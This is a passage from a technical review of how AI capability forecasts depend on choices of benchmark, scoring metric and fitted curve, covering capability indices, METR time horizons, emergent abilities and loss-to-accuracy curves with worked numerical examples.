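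Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this effect by recalculating each model's capability from mathematics or software benchmarks alone. But it rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indices can't show which field is advancing faster. The mix of tests may also affect the general trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

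The ranking of models seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler version of the formula to a different collection of benchmarks, and its ordering of 74 models agrees with Epoch AI's. Newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so many collections of tasks would put them in a similar order. The agreement is weaker support for the distances between models.

An index's uncertainty depends on the statistical model behind it. For their error bars, Ho and colleagues shifted one capability estimate until the overall misfit grew by 5%, which shows how sensitive the fit is but doesn't give a probability. Epoch AI's domain-specific indices use bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from each model's results and refits. For the general index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which starts from broad assumptions about each number, updates them with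 the scores, and produces a 90% interval for each model.

The Bayesian fit also needs an assumption about noise. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter most when the expected score p is 50%, and less near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation of the score = 2σ · √(p(1 − p))

Dividing this scatter by the steepness of the benchmark's curve, α · p(1 − p), converts it into index points. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope α of 0.21. If σ is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, a score of 50% fixes a model's capability to within about 1.9 index points either way, and a score of 95% fixes it to within about 4.4. Assuming instead that the scatter is 10 percentage points at every score would more than double the uncertainty at 95%, to about 10 index points.

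The calculation also shows why some AI models have wider intervals than others. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates how precisely each benchmark can measure a model at each level of capability. A model whose scores are mostly near 0% or 100% will have a wide interval even if it has taken many tests. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, they have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

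Equal steps on the index mean equal changes in the log-odds of success on any given benchmark, but not necessarily equal changes in usefulness. To give the index a more practical meaning, Ho and colleagues related it linearly to the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete. On that basis, they projected that by October 2028 the best models would handle tasks of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

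### Difficulty measured in human time

The task lengths come from METR. Its "50% time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that a given AI model completes half the time. METR assembled 228 software tasks and typically timed professional engineers on about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid timings, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases:

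log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α is the model's ability and t is the time the task takes a human. Under this formula, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the time by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that could rise at different rates in different places. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Half-hour tasks were therefore, on average, barely harder for the models than two-minute ones. Once a model's ability reaches the flat stretch, a small improvement lengthens its time horizon by many minutes, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

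Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. The curves did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual AI models the difference was too small to be conclusive. Much of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

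They also found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of the models' underlying ability almost perfectly, once they put both on the same scale. The match was closer than with their own corrected horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability even though its labels in minutes are misleading over one part of its range.

The consequences for forecasts are more serious, because METR's tasks go up to only about 30 hours and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that. If it flattens again, horizons could rise quickly with little real progress, and if it steepens, they could stall while models continue to improve. The projection of 17 weeks assumes the straight line continues. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses a similar line to estimate human times for benchmarks that lack them, such as SWE-bench Verified. Those estimates can't be precise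 where the true curve is flat, because a task of a given difficulty there could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian leave aside whether the 228 tasks represent real software work. Even if the tasks do, a forecaster still has to decide what counts as an equal step.

### Indistinguishable text instead of tasks

In the Direct Approach (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu measure capability by how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's output from a person's, rather than by benchmarks. They reason that if a model could write whole scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from human ones, it could probably do much of the intellectual work that goes into such papers.

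Loss is useful here because of what the gap above the floor measures. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely every continuation is, both for human writers and for the model. The judge reads a human text and weighs up which of the two produced it. Each token adds, on average, L − E to the log-odds in favour of the human, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss floor. Starting from even odds, the judge needs log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, to be 90% confident. So

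tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

The Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla itself a gap of 0.246, at which the judge needs about 9 tokens. A training run with a hundred times the compute has a gap of 0.124, and the judge needs about 18 tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the gap would have to be about 0.0002.

Human judges are much less perceptive than this ideal one, and Barnett and Besiroglu account for that with a slowdown factor. If an expert needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge, a model that can fool the ideal judge for 1,000 tokens can fool the expert for 10,000.

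They regard the resulting compute estimate as an upper bound because a model can be useful without writing like a person. A programmer doesn't mind if code is recognizably machine-made as long as it works. However, the bound is less secure when a human judges the output. A paper can report an experiment that nobody ran, and a reader may not notice. Producing a convincing paper is then easier than doing the research, and the slowdown factor doesn't account for the difference.

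The forecaster no longer has to choose tasks, but has to decide what kind of text matters, how long the model must go undetected, and how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one. The forecast also depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. If the floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, as the later refit of the Chinchilla data suggests, a model with a loss of 1.94 is about half as far above it and goes undetected for about twice as long.

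These judgements can change the answer far more than swapping one benchmark for another. In the Chinchilla formula, cutting the gap to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute, even when developers split it optimally between parameters and tokens. Requiring 10,000 convincing tokens instead of 1,000 therefore multiplies the estimated compute by about three million, and raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 100 divides it by the same amount.

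## How a task is scored

Scoring the same test in two ways can produce very different trends. One researcher might record the probability a model assigns to each correct answer, while another might record only whether the model chose it. Loss is an average of log probabilities, so a score calculated more directly from probabilities should be easier to predict from loss. Most benchmarks report accuracy, which takes several more calculations to derive from the model's probabilities.

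### From probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed those calculations for multiple-choice questions. An evaluation program usually does the following:

1. It finds the log probability that the model gives to each listed option as a continuation of the question. For the right answer, this is the loss with the sign reversed.
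2. It converts the log probabilities into probabilities.
3. It divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. It marks the model correct if the right answer has a larger share than any other option.

Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model gives both of them a higher probability than a smaller model does:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
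|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share | 40% | 44% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |

The loss improves a lot and the share improves a little, but accuracy doesn't change. If the wrong answer's probability had stayed at 0.03, the right answer's share would have been 57% and the larger model would have been correct. If it had risen to 0.07, the share would have fallen to 36% despite the better loss. Wrong answers can easily gain probability as models improve. For example, a model that learns that the answer is a city will raise the probability of every city on the list.

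To see how much each calculation matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of ARC's two sets of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Converting log probability to probability didn't change the rank correlations, because it kept the models in the same order. When the score was the right answer's share of the total probability of the answer choices, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the correlations for accuracy were weaker still. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks and model families.

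Part of the final drop comes from a score that can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest of ten models gets a question right, the rank correlation is about 0.52, even though no larger model does worse than a smaller one. The 0-or-1 score can't explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that changes in the wrong answers' probabilities don't simply cancel out over many questions. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the probability across four options will be correct if the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 60%. The wrong answers average 20% in both cases, so their average doesn't show whether the model is correct. Average accuracy can still follow a regular trend, as Gadre and colleagues found, but the loss on right answers isn't enough to determine that accuracy.

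### Tasks with many steps

In a long task, a single mistake can spoil the whole result. If a task requires 100 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is p^100.

| Success rate per step | Average errors per 100 steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above. A researcher who counts errors will see steady progress, while one who counts completed tasks will see almost nothing and then a sudden jump. A test of single steps, by contrast, would look nearly saturated at 99%, and the improvement to 99.9% would seem trivial.

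Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete with success rate s:

number of steps ≈ ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the length from 69 steps to 693.

Their experiments show that a constant p can be too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models handled the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely. This effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. The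 formula can also be too pessimistic, since it assumes a model never corrects a mistake.

Allowing several attempts has the opposite effect to adding steps. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. For a model that solves it 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 10%. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a small test with one attempt per problem, but easy with 100. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the number of attempts affects both the constants of the fitted curve and the reliability of its predictions. The right number depends on how the model will be used. Many attempts make sense if a program can check the answers quickly, but not if the first mistake deletes a customer's data.

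### Loss thresholds

On some tests, scores stay at chance until the loss falls below a certain level. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training.

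On eight datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Du and colleagues describe the pattern as

normalised score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

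where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls.

The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes, which supports using loss instead of size to predict when improvement will begin. But a forecaster has to know where the threshold is. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens. All of them scored close to chance on these four datasets, so a forecaster could not have located the threshold from those results.

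The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

They also checked whether the threshold came from scoring each answer as right or wrong. On MMLU and C-Eval, they tried the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With both, real improvement still began near the same loss.

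The Brier score had been improving before then, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability. A model that always put all its probability on option A would average 1.5 if the right answers were evenly spread across the options. It could halve that score by switching to equal probabilities, without learning anything about the questions.

### Do sudden gains come from the metric?

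Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since 2022, when a paper defined "emergent abilities" as those present in large language models but not in small ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the jumps came mainly from the metric, the rule for scoring answers. Even if the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly, the probability of getting them all right can rise abruptly, as in the 100-step example.

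They tested the idea on the arithmetic abilities of GPT-3 models. When only an exact answer counted, scores on longer sums jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the scores improved smoothly. Using more test questions also showed that the smaller models were already above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models also disappeared when the researchers switched from right-or-wrong scoring to the Brier score.

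Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, defended it in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit doesn't make 37 a useful answer. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict the exact score, but at the time had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Some jumps also remained when the metric changed. When models transliterated text using the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, even the loss on the correct answer had a sharp bend.

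Du and colleagues also challenged the LaMDA result. They suspected that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was not evidence of growing ability.

Much of the disagreement is about which continuous metric to use. The probability of the right answer can rise smoothly while the model still can't distinguish it from the wrong ones. A metric that compares the options may then show a threshold, even though the loss on the right answer doesn't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that scoring can create a jump, but a smooth loss curve doesn't show steady progress on the task.

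Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. But for many real tasks, nobody knows in advance which smaller skills to measure, so forecasters may not find an equivalent of jump height.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where performance changes abruptly even under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all.

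Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that jumps can also come from the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, repeating the training at each size with different seeds, and tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded.

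The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. They also found two groups on MMLU after partly resetting a model with half a billion parameters and retraining it with 80 different seeds. One group had near-zero accuracy because the models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When they used a model three times as large, every seed produced a score of about 25% or higher.

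An expected score can therefore mislead a forecaster. If 30% of training runs score 80% and the rest score zero, the average is 24%, a score that no run gets. The forecast should give the chance of success separately from the likely score of a successful model. How much this matters for the largest models is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues could run many repeats only by using small models or retraining existing ones.

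A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden learning either. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many abrupt improvements that disappear when researchers average the loss over all the data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues found that small models did well on grammar questions containing phrases from their training text before they did well on questions with unfamiliar phrases. During that delay, the loss on the unfamiliar phrases also fell substantially for most of the grammar rules tested, then changed little.

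### Finding a trend in scores near zero

When a weak model scores close to zero, a finer measurement may still show progress. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found steady improvement among small models that ordinary tests were too coarse to detect. A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions first fell while scores on easy ones rose. In still larger models, scores on hard questions rose too, and the overall score began to climb.

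Another way to avoid zeros is to make the questions easier by a known amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The researchers fitted one formula to model scale and help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do on the original questions.

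In their main test, a stronger model that could see the solution gave the weaker model hints by influencing each token of its answer. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times that compute to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9%, and a standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

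The method needs a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the help, so it would be harder to use for tasks that nobody has solved. The main comparison also excludes families in which every model scored zero without help. Those families would have been a useful test of whether the method predicts improvements that don't happen.

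## Which curve is assumed between loss and error

After settling on the tasks and the scoring, a forecaster still has to choose a curve that maps loss to score. Researchers have proposed several kinds, which can fit the same results closely and still give very different forecasts.

### Four models, three forecasts

In an invented example, four models with losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 have normalised accuracies of 3.9%, 8.3%, 16.8% and 31.0%. Three forecasters predict the normalised accuracy of a model with a loss of 2.1.

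The first forecaster draws a straight line through the last two results, between which a 0.2 drop in loss added 14.2 percentage points. At that rate, a further drop of 0.3 would add 21.3 points, which gives a forecast of 52%.

The second notices that the score has roughly doubled with each drop of 0.2, and draws an exponential curve through the first and last results:

score = 0.310 · exp(−3.45(L − 2.4))

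It misses the middle two results by about 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points. At a loss of 2.1 it gives 87%.

The third uses a logistic curve with its midpoint at 2.2 and a steepness of 4:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(4(L − 2.2)))

Here each 0.2 drop in loss multiplies the odds, score / (1 − score), by 2.2. The curve fits all four results exactly and gives a score of 60% at a loss of 2.1.

| Loss | Measured score | Straight line | Logistic | Exponential |
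|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.9% | −11.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2.8 | 8.3% | 2.6% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 2.6 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| 2.4 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 2.1 | – | 52% | 60% | 87% |
| 1.94 (Chinchilla) | – | 64% | 74% | 151% |
| 1.69 (Chinchilla's floor) | – | 81% | 88% | 359% |

The forecasts differ even more on when a model will score 90%. The exponential reaches 90% at a loss of 2.09. If the losses are for the same text and tokenizer as Chinchilla's, the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss for a model with 14 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens, which takes a twenty-fifth of Chinchilla's compute. The logistic curve reaches 90% at a loss of 1.65 and the straight line at 1.57. Both losses are below the formula's floor of 1.69, so under either curve no model would ever score 90%.

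### The exponential

The second forecaster's curve is a version of the one Gadre and colleagues use, Err = ε − k · exp(−γL), which has three free constants. The example fixes ε at 1, because a model that only guesses has a normalised error of 100%. That leaves k and γ free.

Gadre and colleagues chose this form because the average error of their models seemed to decay exponentially as loss fell, whichever of three datasets they trained on. The formula is also a power law in perplexity:

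Err = ε − k · perplexity^(−γ)

The error levels off at high losses, but at low losses it falls faster and faster until the loss reaches its floor. With some constants, the error at the floor is below zero, as in the example, where the score reaches 359%.

A theoretical argument for the exponential applies when a model has to produce an exact sequence of tokens. If the answer has ℓ tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 1/perplexity, the probability of getting them all right is perplexity^(−ℓ). The error is then 1 − exp(−ℓL), which is the formula above with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Gadre and colleagues point out this special case, which comes from earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues, but they fit all three constants to data.

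The argument depends on the loss on the answer, but forecasters usually have the loss on general text. The example's exponential can be rewritten as exp(−3.45(L − 2.06)). This amounts to assuming that the answer is about 3.45 tokens long and that the loss on each token is always 2.06 lower than the loss on general text. Under this assumption, when the general loss reaches 2.06, the loss on the answer is zero and the score is 100%. The loss on the answer can't go below zero, so the assumed relation between the two losses has to break down by then.

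### The logistic curve

The plain logistic curve has two constants, a midpoint and a steepness, and runs from 0 to 100%. Finnveden used one in the 2020 forecast, with the logarithm of loss on the horizontal axis. A more flexible version adds two constants for the levels at the bottom and top:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

The score is close to b at high losses and approaches a + b at low ones. The extra constants allow for a test with faulty questions, on which even a perfect model would score below 100%. Van Adrichem and colleagues' formula for hints adds a separate floor to adjustable upper and lower levels, so accuracy can stay completely flat until some point and then follow an S-curve.

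Results from weak models provide little information about the top of the curve. In the example, a logistic curve that levels off at 80% can pass within 0.3 percentage points of all four results, but it predicts 55% instead of 60% at a loss of 2.1. Lourie and colleagues also describe S-curves as difficult to extrapolate.

There is good evidence that logistic curves describe existing models well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted them to the relation between benchmark accuracy and several other measures, including loss. The curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. The paper also describes how Meta used a logistic curve for its Llama 3 models to convert the predicted loss on correct answers into accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

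### The straight line

The simplest proposal is score = a − b·L, where L is the loss and a and b are constants. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that it worked across models from many developers. They tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. To compare models with different tokenizers, they measured loss in bits per character, on text recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because more context makes the next token easier to predict.

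The average score and the average loss had a correlation of −0.93, and the scores typically lay about 3.1 percentage points from the line. Huang and colleagues consider this error small because rewording a prompt can easily shift a score by a few points. They call the linear relationship a universal principle.

A strong correlation is weaker evidence of a straight line than it sounds. The four results in the invented example have a correlation of −0.97 with loss, although the score doubles at nearly every step. The typical distance from the line is more informative, but it too applies only to the range of models tested. Huang and colleagues deliberately used only well-trained models, which left out the flat beginning of the curve, and they warn that their findings may not hold for models in which the abilities have yet to emerge. At the other end of the curve, the correlation was weaker on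 HellaSwag (−0.88), where average accuracy was already above 80%, than on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge (−0.95). They suggest that HellaSwag was close to saturation, as expected near the top of an S-curve.

A straight line has no upper or lower limit. In the example, it predicts −11.6% for the model that scored 3.9%, and it would pass 100% if the loss could fall far enough. No one expects it to hold at those extremes. The argument for using it is that models make much of their progress in the middle of the range, where a line may be accurate enough.

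Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, challenged the straight-line assumption for coding. They tested newer models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on a wider range of tasks, such as repairing and explaining code, in several programming languages. They also gave each model a little extra training on how to format its answers, so that correct code wouldn't be marked wrong because a program couldn't find it in the reply.

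They found that the logarithm of the average score, rather than the score itself, was close to linear in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956. Their typical error was 0.057 with the logarithm and 0.115 without it, though these figures are hard to compare if the first is in units of log score and the second in units of score. They suggest that Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they had looked at one end of a curve, where it was nearly straight.

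The relationship that Xuyang and colleagues call logarithmic is the same as the second forecaster's exponential. If log score = a − b·L, then score = exp(a − b·L), which is Gadre and colleagues' formula with ε = 1. It also eventually predicts scores above 100% as loss falls. The two groups also used different models, tasks and training, so their disagreement isn't only about the curve.

### Curves with breaks

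None of these curves can rise, pause and rise again, or get worse before getting better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. It joins several power laws smoothly, and each join is called a break. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is the error and x is whatever increases, such as compute or the amount of training data. On logarithmic scales, and leaving aside the constant a, the curve is close to one straight line before the break and another after it. The constants do the following:

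- a is the error that remains however large x becomes, provided the last stretch of the curve slopes downwards.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the slope before the break, and is zero if models are only guessing.
- c₁ is the change in slope at the break.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- f controls how gradual the break is, with small values giving a sharp one.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the number of constants as 3 + 3k for a curve with k breaks. Even a curve with one break has six constants, too many to determine from four models.

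To use the formula with loss, a forecaster needs a quantity that rises as models improve, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) divides a typical loss by the model's loss. It then fits a one-break curve to the error and limits predicted accuracy to between 0 and 100%, because the formula can give values outside that range. The paper uses this curve as a baseline for a learned predictor that assumes no fixed shape.

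Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right, so they judged it by its predictions for larger values of x. Across 20 language datasets, it extrapolated better than four simpler formulas 75% of the time, and the next best formula did so 10% of the time. Half of the datasets record a model's loss instead of its score on a task. Of the ten that record task scores, their formula extrapolated best on seven. All ten come from models with 262 million parameters trained on increasing amounts of data, and they cover only five tasks, each tested with one and with two worked examples in the prompt.

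The formula can fit a sharp break in a curve, but it can't be used to predict one from results before the break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, repeating the training more than 1,000 times for each amount of data. The curve turned sharply at around 415 training examples, but they needed results extending to at least 720 examples to extrapolate it accurately. Even with noise-free data generated from the fitted formula, they needed results up to 415.

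### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues leave loss out altogether and predict accuracy from training compute C:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

The score is rescaled so that guessing gives 0, and A and α are the only free constants. As compute increases, the score rises from near zero towards 100% along an S-curve. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 30%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 47%, 62% and 74%. Models with a tenth and a hundredth of the original compute would score 15% and 5%. When compute is on a logarithmic scale, the curve is steepest at a score of 37%, compared with 50% for a plain logistic curve.

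OpenAI had done something similar for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted several formulas to the runs that used up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the accuracy of larger models. In their main comparison, all the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest used 6.7 times as much compute as that cutoff.

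| Method | Average error on larger models (percentage points) | Typical error in the fitted range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to score, power law above | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Compute to score, one-break curve | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Compute to loss to score, straight line | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Compute to loss to score, logistic curve | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The one-break curve fits the smaller models best but predicts the larger ones less accurately than the two-constant formula, probably because its extra constants let it fit some of the noise. The difference isn't consistent across benchmarks, however. Krajewski and colleagues compare the two methods on 12 benchmarks, and each method has the smaller absolute error on six.

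Both methods that predict loss first and then use it to predict the score do much worse. Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, because any mistake in the predicted loss passes into the predicted score. The size of this effect depends on the curve. In the invented example, predicting a loss of 2.08 for a model whose loss is actually 2.10 raises the logistic forecast by about 2 percentage points and the exponential forecast by about 6.

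But compounding may not be the whole explanation. Krajewski and colleagues say that the two-step curves often fit the smaller models better than the direct ones, but the right-hand column shows that they fit worse on average. The straight line and the logistic curve may have had the wrong shape. Putting the larger models' measured losses into the second curve could separate the two explanations by showing how much of the error remained.

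Xu and colleagues also found that going through training loss gave larger errors than extrapolating each benchmark's score directly from compute. The direct method looks like the better choice for a developer scaling up a fixed recipe, but it assumes that only compute changes. If a better training method lowers the loss without using more compute, a curve based on compute won't reflect the improvement, whereas one based on loss can.

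Even a change in the number of tokens per parameter requires a different formula. Krajewski and colleagues propose

−ln(score) = A/N^α + B/D^β

which has the same form as the Chinchilla law but no floor, because they assume that a model with unlimited parameters and data would answer every question correctly. It has four constants, and its average error on the runs they held back was 1.8 percentage points. They also offer a version with a lower ceiling, for benchmarks that contain faulty questions.

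Their tests leave out the part of the curve where forecasting is hardest, because they fitted the power law only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. They caution that extrapolation becomes reliable only after a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

The curve that best fits existing models is often not the best guide to future ones, and the invented example shows why. When scores are low, a logistic curve is almost an exponential, because the 1 in 1 + exp(4(L − 2.2)) is small compared with the other term. At a loss of 3.0, dropping the 1 changes the score only from 3.9% to 4.1%. Around 50%, the logistic curve is almost a straight line. Someone who has seen only one of these parts can easily mistake the curve for an exponential or a straight line.

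Real scores also contain noise. If each score in the example came from a test of 1,000 questions whose answers can't be guessed, random variation would typically shift the second score by 0.9 percentage points and the third by 1.2. The exponential's misses of 0.5 and 1.2 points could therefore easily be noise, yet its forecast at a loss of 2.1 is 27 points higher than the logistic curve's.

The exponential can fit even more closely if ε is free, as in Gadre and colleagues' own fits. With ε = 1.02, γ = 2.82 and a suitable k, it passes within 0.2 percentage points of all four scores and predicts 75% at a loss of 2.1. The test would need about 25,000 questions to reduce the noise in the second score to the size of the largest miss. So two curves can be hard to tell apart in practice on the existing models and still differ by 15 points in their predictions for the next one.

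Several curves can also fit real data almost equally well. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team, measured how AI agents improve while working on a task for 12 hours or more. It plots scores against working time instead of loss, but the problem of choosing a curve is the same. The researchers averaged scores over many tasks and fitted four different S-curves, each with three constants. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical errors were 0.390, 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717.

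The data therefore support an S-curve over a straight line, but hardly distinguish among the four S-curves. The researchers prefer the logistic curve, which has the smallest error by a tiny margin, and defend the choice with a theory of how agents learn. Another of the four, the log-Gompertz curve, is Krajewski and colleagues' power law with time in place of compute and an adjustable ceiling.

### What bounds and theory can add

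A forecaster can rule out some curves without new data, because a score can't exceed 100%. The example's exponential must therefore be wrong for losses below 2.06. It could still be right at 2.1, where it gives a score of 87%. But a real curve climbing that steeply at 87% would soon have to bend very sharply to stay within 100%, so a forecaster has reason to trust the exponential less as it nears the limit.

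The loss floor also bounds the score, but this bound is less certain. No one has observed the floor, and the logistic curve was fitted to models that scored 31% or less. With a floor of 1.69, the curve allows a maximum score of 88%, so a model would never reach 90%. With the floor of 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the maximum is 82%. If the true floor were 1.60, a model could reach 90%.

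Theory can help by connecting the curve to the way a task works. The argument about exact sequences favours an exponential for short answers that a model must produce word for word, at least while scores are low. For a question with two options, the right answer's share of the probability is

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−difference))

where the difference is between the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers. If that difference grows in proportion to the fall in loss, the share follows a logistic curve exactly. The condition is demanding, since the wrong answer's probability can move in either direction as models improve.

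A benchmark's average score also depends on how difficulty varies between its questions. In the earlier example of 20 tasks with evenly spaced loss thresholds, the average followed roughly a straight line. If most thresholds lie near the middle of the range, the average follows an S-curve. If the thresholds form two clusters, it rises, levels off and rises again. On this account, no single curve is correct for all benchmarks, because the people who write the questions help to determine the curve's shape. Krajewski and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they chose their formula by experiment instead of deriving it.

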